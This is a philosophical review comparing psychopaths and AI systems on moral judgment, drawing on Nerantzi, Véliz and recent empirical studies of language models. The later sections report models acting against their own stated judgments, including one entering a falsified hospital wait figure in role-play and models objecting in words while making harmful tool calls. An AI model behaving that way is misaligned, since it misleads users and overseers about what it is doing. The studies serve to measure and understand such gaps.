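Nerantzi uses "AI" to mean a system, not necessarily a language model, designed to achieve the goals people give it as well as possible. She uses "psychopath" to mean someone who is callous and manipulative but not impulsive, and who is more likely to work in finance than to be in prison. She thinks both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and are good at finding means to their ends. Both can imitate feelings they don't have. Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath, wrote from prison that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A customer-service chatbot can similarly detect that a caller is angry and reply soothingly.

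Nerantzi concedes several differences between psychopaths and AI systems. Psychopaths are conscious human beings who can suffer, but she sees too little evidence that any AI system is conscious or can feel anything. People can also reconsider their goals, whereas the systems she has in mind pursue goals that someone else chose. Finally, the two lack moral emotions for different reasons. Psychopaths could in principle feel guilt but have a disorder that prevents it, while she thinks an AI system can't feel guilt because it can't feel anything.

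Nerantzi avoids the objection that psychopaths are too irrational for the comparison by choosing psychopaths who plan well. But some of her evidence about their moral understanding comes from Blair's patients, who were in detention. She writes that psychopaths treat all wrongs as breaches of convention, although Blair's psychopaths tended to say that even talking in class would still be unacceptable if a teacher allowed it.

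Most writers on AI deny that AI systems are responsible for the harm they cause, partly because these systems have no moral emotions. Nerantzi concludes that if this is a good reason, it is also a reason to excuse psychopaths, whom courts currently hold responsible. But if courts are right about psychopaths, a lack of moral emotions can't be enough to exempt an AI system. She doesn't choose between these positions, and she accepts that other differences could justify treating psychopaths and AI systems differently.

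Someone who exempts AI systems from blame because they can't suffer can still blame psychopaths, who can. Nerantzi mentions research linking psychopaths' callousness to a high tolerance for pain, which might make this difference smaller. But someone with a high tolerance for pain can still suffer when punished, as Cleckley's patient Chester did when he was confined.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that without feeling there can't be a moral agent at all. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, protect the weak, insult people and betray them, just as we do, but have never felt pain, pleasure or remorse. Her argument comes to roughly this:

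1. To understand what it is to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
2. Only someone with this kind of understanding can act for moral reasons.
3. Moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms have no experiences.
5. So they are not moral agents.

For example, a robot might offer to carry your groceries. Véliz says that your aching arms do not give the robot a reason to help, because it does not know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. She thinks sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain) is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, so the fact that psychopaths can feel pain does not count against her view. She describes psychopaths as able to report what others think is right and wrong but having no moral convictions, which is close to Hare's inverted-commas reading.

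Premise 1 is plausible about pain, but many wrongs don't hurt anyone. Nora can explain, without mentioning suffering, why she shouldn't read her dead brother's diary. Véliz could reply that a being that had never cared about anything couldn't see why promises matter. But her conclusion is about agency and accountability, and even if the reply is right, showing that a chatbot isn't a moral agent doesn't show that it makes no moral judgments, since young children can make them without being fully accountable.

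Other philosophers deny that moral competence depends on feeling. As Nerantzi reports, Maibom argues that empathy is only one route to deep moral understanding. Philosophers influenced by T. M. Scanlon, including Talbert, think that a general ability to reason about what to do is enough for responsibility, because dismissing a moral reason is itself a judgment. These arguments concern psychopaths, who certainly hold views, so anyone who applies them to a chatbot must first show that it holds views too.

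A functionalist would say that if a machine responds to moral reasons just as a good person does, nothing more is needed. Véliz answers that machines will follow imperfect substitutes for morality, such as a rule against making people cry, which gives the wrong result when a child needs a vaccination. This is a prediction about behavior, which researchers can test. She also worries that if we blame machines, the people who build them will escape blame. That is a good reason to assign responsibility carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a machine can judge an act wrong.

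### How well models handle moral questions

When researchers write that a model "judged" an act wrong, they usually mean only that it gave that answer. By this standard, language models have been good at moral judgment for some time. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, a student had written one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 had generated the other. Without knowing this, the participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When later asked to pick out the computer's passages, they did better than chance, perhaps because those passages were better.

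But a system might produce good explanations only because it has learned what people typically write. Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to math questions would also reproduce their mistakes. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Kilov and colleagues tested models on two sets of stories. On standard stories from published datasets, models generally did better than people without expert training. On new stories that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. The published stories may have made the task easier by mentioning little except the morally relevant facts. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so later ones may do better.

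Models can also give suspiciously sophisticated moral reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat 2026) classified more than 600 answers from 13 models using Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most answers belonged to the two highest stages, whatever the model's size, whereas most human adults reason at the stage below those. Some models systematically gave reasons that didn't match the action they chose, as a speaker who has memorized impressive arguments might.

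### What happens inside the models

Researchers can examine the inner workings of a language model far more closely than those of a psychopath. They can copy the activity of one component from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) applies this method to 14 small and medium-sized open models. Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may be more likely to continue with "justified" than with "wrong". A component that affects which word is more likely might be responding to the moral content, to any judgment of conduct, moral or not, or just to the word "morally".

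To separate these possibilities, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of someone's reasoning, and a third group described better and worse things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers gave the models each pair with and without the word "morally".

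The components are attention heads, which carry information between the words of a text. In each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral, and measured their share of the total effect that all heads had on the answer. With "morally" in the prompt, this share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other standards (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, so the heads were if anything slightly less important for moral pairs. In a separate set of moral scenarios, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The models apparently use the same heads to evaluate moral violations, such as theft, as they use for other faults, such as a rude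 remark or a risky shortcut.

Liga and colleagues also examined "features", which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from a model and often label by topic. The features that seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" and much less to what the phrase was about. A researcher who had tested them only on sentences containing those words could easily have concluded that they showed a grasp of morality, when they were mostly detecting the words.

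But when a prompt asked what each pair was "a matter of", every model's answer matched the human raters' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal signal for the moral standard weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. So the models distinguish moral from other standards, but the distinction has only a small effect on their verdicts.

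This doesn't show that the models lack the concept of moral wrongness. Some psychologists think people also make moral judgments with a general capacity for evaluating conduct, but nobody concludes that people therefore lack moral concepts.

Other studies find more structure that is specific to morality. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models represented care, fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns separately from one another and from social norms, and strengthening one of these representations could shift the models' moral answers. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that six moral concerns also had distinct but related representations in models trained only to predict text, and not yet to be helpful or polite. The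 average similarity between these representations was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of nonmoral concepts.

These results are some evidence that language models have moral concepts if having a concept requires only sorting cases and drawing inferences, and if a model can have concepts at all. Poor performance on the stories with buried facts would then be evidence against full mastery. If having a moral concept also requires feeling or a disposition to act, the results are not evidence that models have moral concepts.

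### Whether models' choices follow their judgments

Testing whether a model acts on its moral judgments requires asking for the judgment and the choice separately. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the wait is under 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. She can enter the true figure, enter 29 minutes or ask for an extension. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure. But when given the role of Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

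Reblitz-Richardson looked most closely at 136 scenarios in which OLMo-3's judgment was stable and it chose the forbidden option at least 15% of the time. In 19% of those where the comparison was possible, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong. This figure fell to 10% when the incentive was removed from the story and rose to 58% when the model was instructed to do wrong. Because the scenarios were selected partly for the model's bad choices, the 19% doesn't show how often it acts against its judgment in general.

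The probabilities that the model assigned to the forbidden option give a more precise measure:

| | When choosing as Dana | When judging Dana | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the incentive | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without the incentive | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The model's choices differed from its judgments even without the incentive, perhaps because it reasoned before judging but had to choose immediately. The incentive widened this gap by about 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). Reasoning about the stakes before choosing brought the model's choices closer to its judgments.

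OLMo-3 therefore seems more like a weak-willed person than an amoralist, especially since it does better when it has time to think. Three of the other four models that Reblitz-Richardson tested showed no detectable gap between their stated judgments and their actions. The exception was a chat model that Meta trained from a Llama model. The research institute Ai2 trained its own chat model from the same Llama model, and it was one of the three without a detectable gap. So whether a model acts on its stated judgments depends partly on its later training, and developers may be able to reduce the gap.

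In other scenarios, where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and an OpenAI model towards the rule. This resembles Blair's patients, who mentioned victims less often than other offenders did. But developers train models to follow instructions, and this training could explain why the models favour written rules even if they aren't insensitive to victims.

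Other studies report larger gaps that are harder to interpret. Strakhov and Claude (the AI model is listed as an author), cited by Reblitz-Richardson, found that nine models reversed 47.6% of 351 choices between judging a dilemma and acting in it. They recorded only one judgment and one action for each comparison, so some reversals were probably due to chance, and they counted reversals in either direction. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 condemned harmless but taboo acts and then often helped people who asked to do them. Tolerant people do this too, and GPT-5 always refused when a request was openly malicious.

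The most striking mismatches between models' words and actions occur when they use software tools. *Lumen-bench* (2026) covers 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, an AI judge found that the model had taken a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The figure was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and about 1% for GPT-4.1, and three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, made no such calls. A person who said "I won't do this, it's wrong" while doing it would seem hypocritical or very confused. A model's words and tool call may simply come from inconsistent parts of its training.

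Some models' choices closely match their moral judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who sees a friend, relative or stranger commit a crime: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the models would report it themselves. The models predicted that people would often protect those close to them, but their own decisions mostly matched their judgments of what was right. However, it is easy to say that one would report a friend, especially for a model, which has no friends.

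A match between a model's choices and its judgments doesn't show that the judgments motivate the choices. Training might have produced the approved judgment and the approved choice without making either depend on the other. A better test would be to change a model's verdict by altering its internal workings, as Yu and colleagues did, and see whether it also acts differently in a case like Dana's. If it did, its judgments would at least affect its actions, as people's judgments usually do through motivation. Véliz would still deny that the model cared, because she thinks caring has to be felt.

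Models' reports about their feelings are weak evidence of whether they have any. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which four leading models said they felt conflicted about ethical dilemmas and then chose decisively. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), models did well on tests of understanding people's emotions but scored below people on tests of sharing them, which is the pattern psychologists expect of psychopaths. But tests of sharing emotions usually rely on self-reports, and a model may score low because its developers trained it not to claim feelings.

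### Whether models have taken the moral/conventional task

No one seems to have published a study of how language models answer Blair's most important question, whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten acts that included both moral and conventional wrongs, but they asked it only to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong.

An older system called Delphi, which researchers built to predict people's moral judgments, did badly on a related test. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi called 11 of 16 merely odd acts "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People had given these acts an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi was too strict, like Blair's patients. Blair explained his patients' strictness by their hope of early release, which an AI system doesn't have, so the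 same strictness in a current model would need a different explanation.

A modern model would probably pass the standard moral/conventional test, but this would prove little, because psychologists have discussed the test's examples, such as hitting and talking in class, for decades, and models have learned from what they wrote. Researchers could instead invent a school with unfamiliar rules, describe some harms without using words like "hurt", and vary who gives permission. A model that distinguished a teacher's permission from the victim's consent would show a better grasp of moral wrongness than one that only recognized the famous examples, though it still might not care about the victims.

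### Which human case fits best

A model that has only learned to predict text is much like Hare's inverted-commas speaker, since it has learned what people call wrong. The comparison fails once developers train the model towards a particular character, because its answers may depart from common opinion. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those typical of human ethics. Claude couldn't meet this standard just by knowing what people call dishonest, so Anthropic wants it, at least on honesty, to do more than know about a value. In the test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would have violated a moral rule such as honesty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. This difference would be hard to explain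 if both models were just reporting common opinion.

A defender of Hare could say that each model only reports its developer's code, but a model that also follows the code does more than report it.

Psychopaths and chatbots can both discuss feelings they apparently don't have. But psychopathy is a clinical deficit, which psychologists identify by comparing a person with other people. A chatbot that feels no guilt need not be defective, and many items on Hare's psychopathy checklist, such as juvenile delinquency, couldn't apply to it.

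Like a language model, the lone amoralist in a moral community learned moral words from people who care about morality. On the communal version of internalism, those people's motivation could make his verdicts moral judgments. But the amoralist is by definition unmoved by his verdicts, and the studies of models' choices don't show that models are unmoved by theirs. It is also unclear whether a chatbot belongs to the community of people who use it.

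Of the four comparisons, the blind user of color words seems to fit language models best. She learned about color without the experience most people learn from, and a language model has apparently learned about wrongness without guilt or sympathy. Unlike the other comparisons, this one doesn't imply that the model is indifferent or only repeats other people's opinions. The comparison fails in another respect, because nobody doubts that the blind woman has beliefs about tomatoes, whereas philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any beliefs.

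The comparison with the blind woman also leaves out how a model acts. In its behavior, a well-trained chatbot may be more like the unfeeling man who has a fixed policy of avoiding whatever he works out to be wrong. If he can judge that an act is wrong, a lack of feeling doesn't prevent a chatbot from doing so. But on Denham's account, neither makes the basic kind of moral judgment, however reliably they avoid wrong acts.
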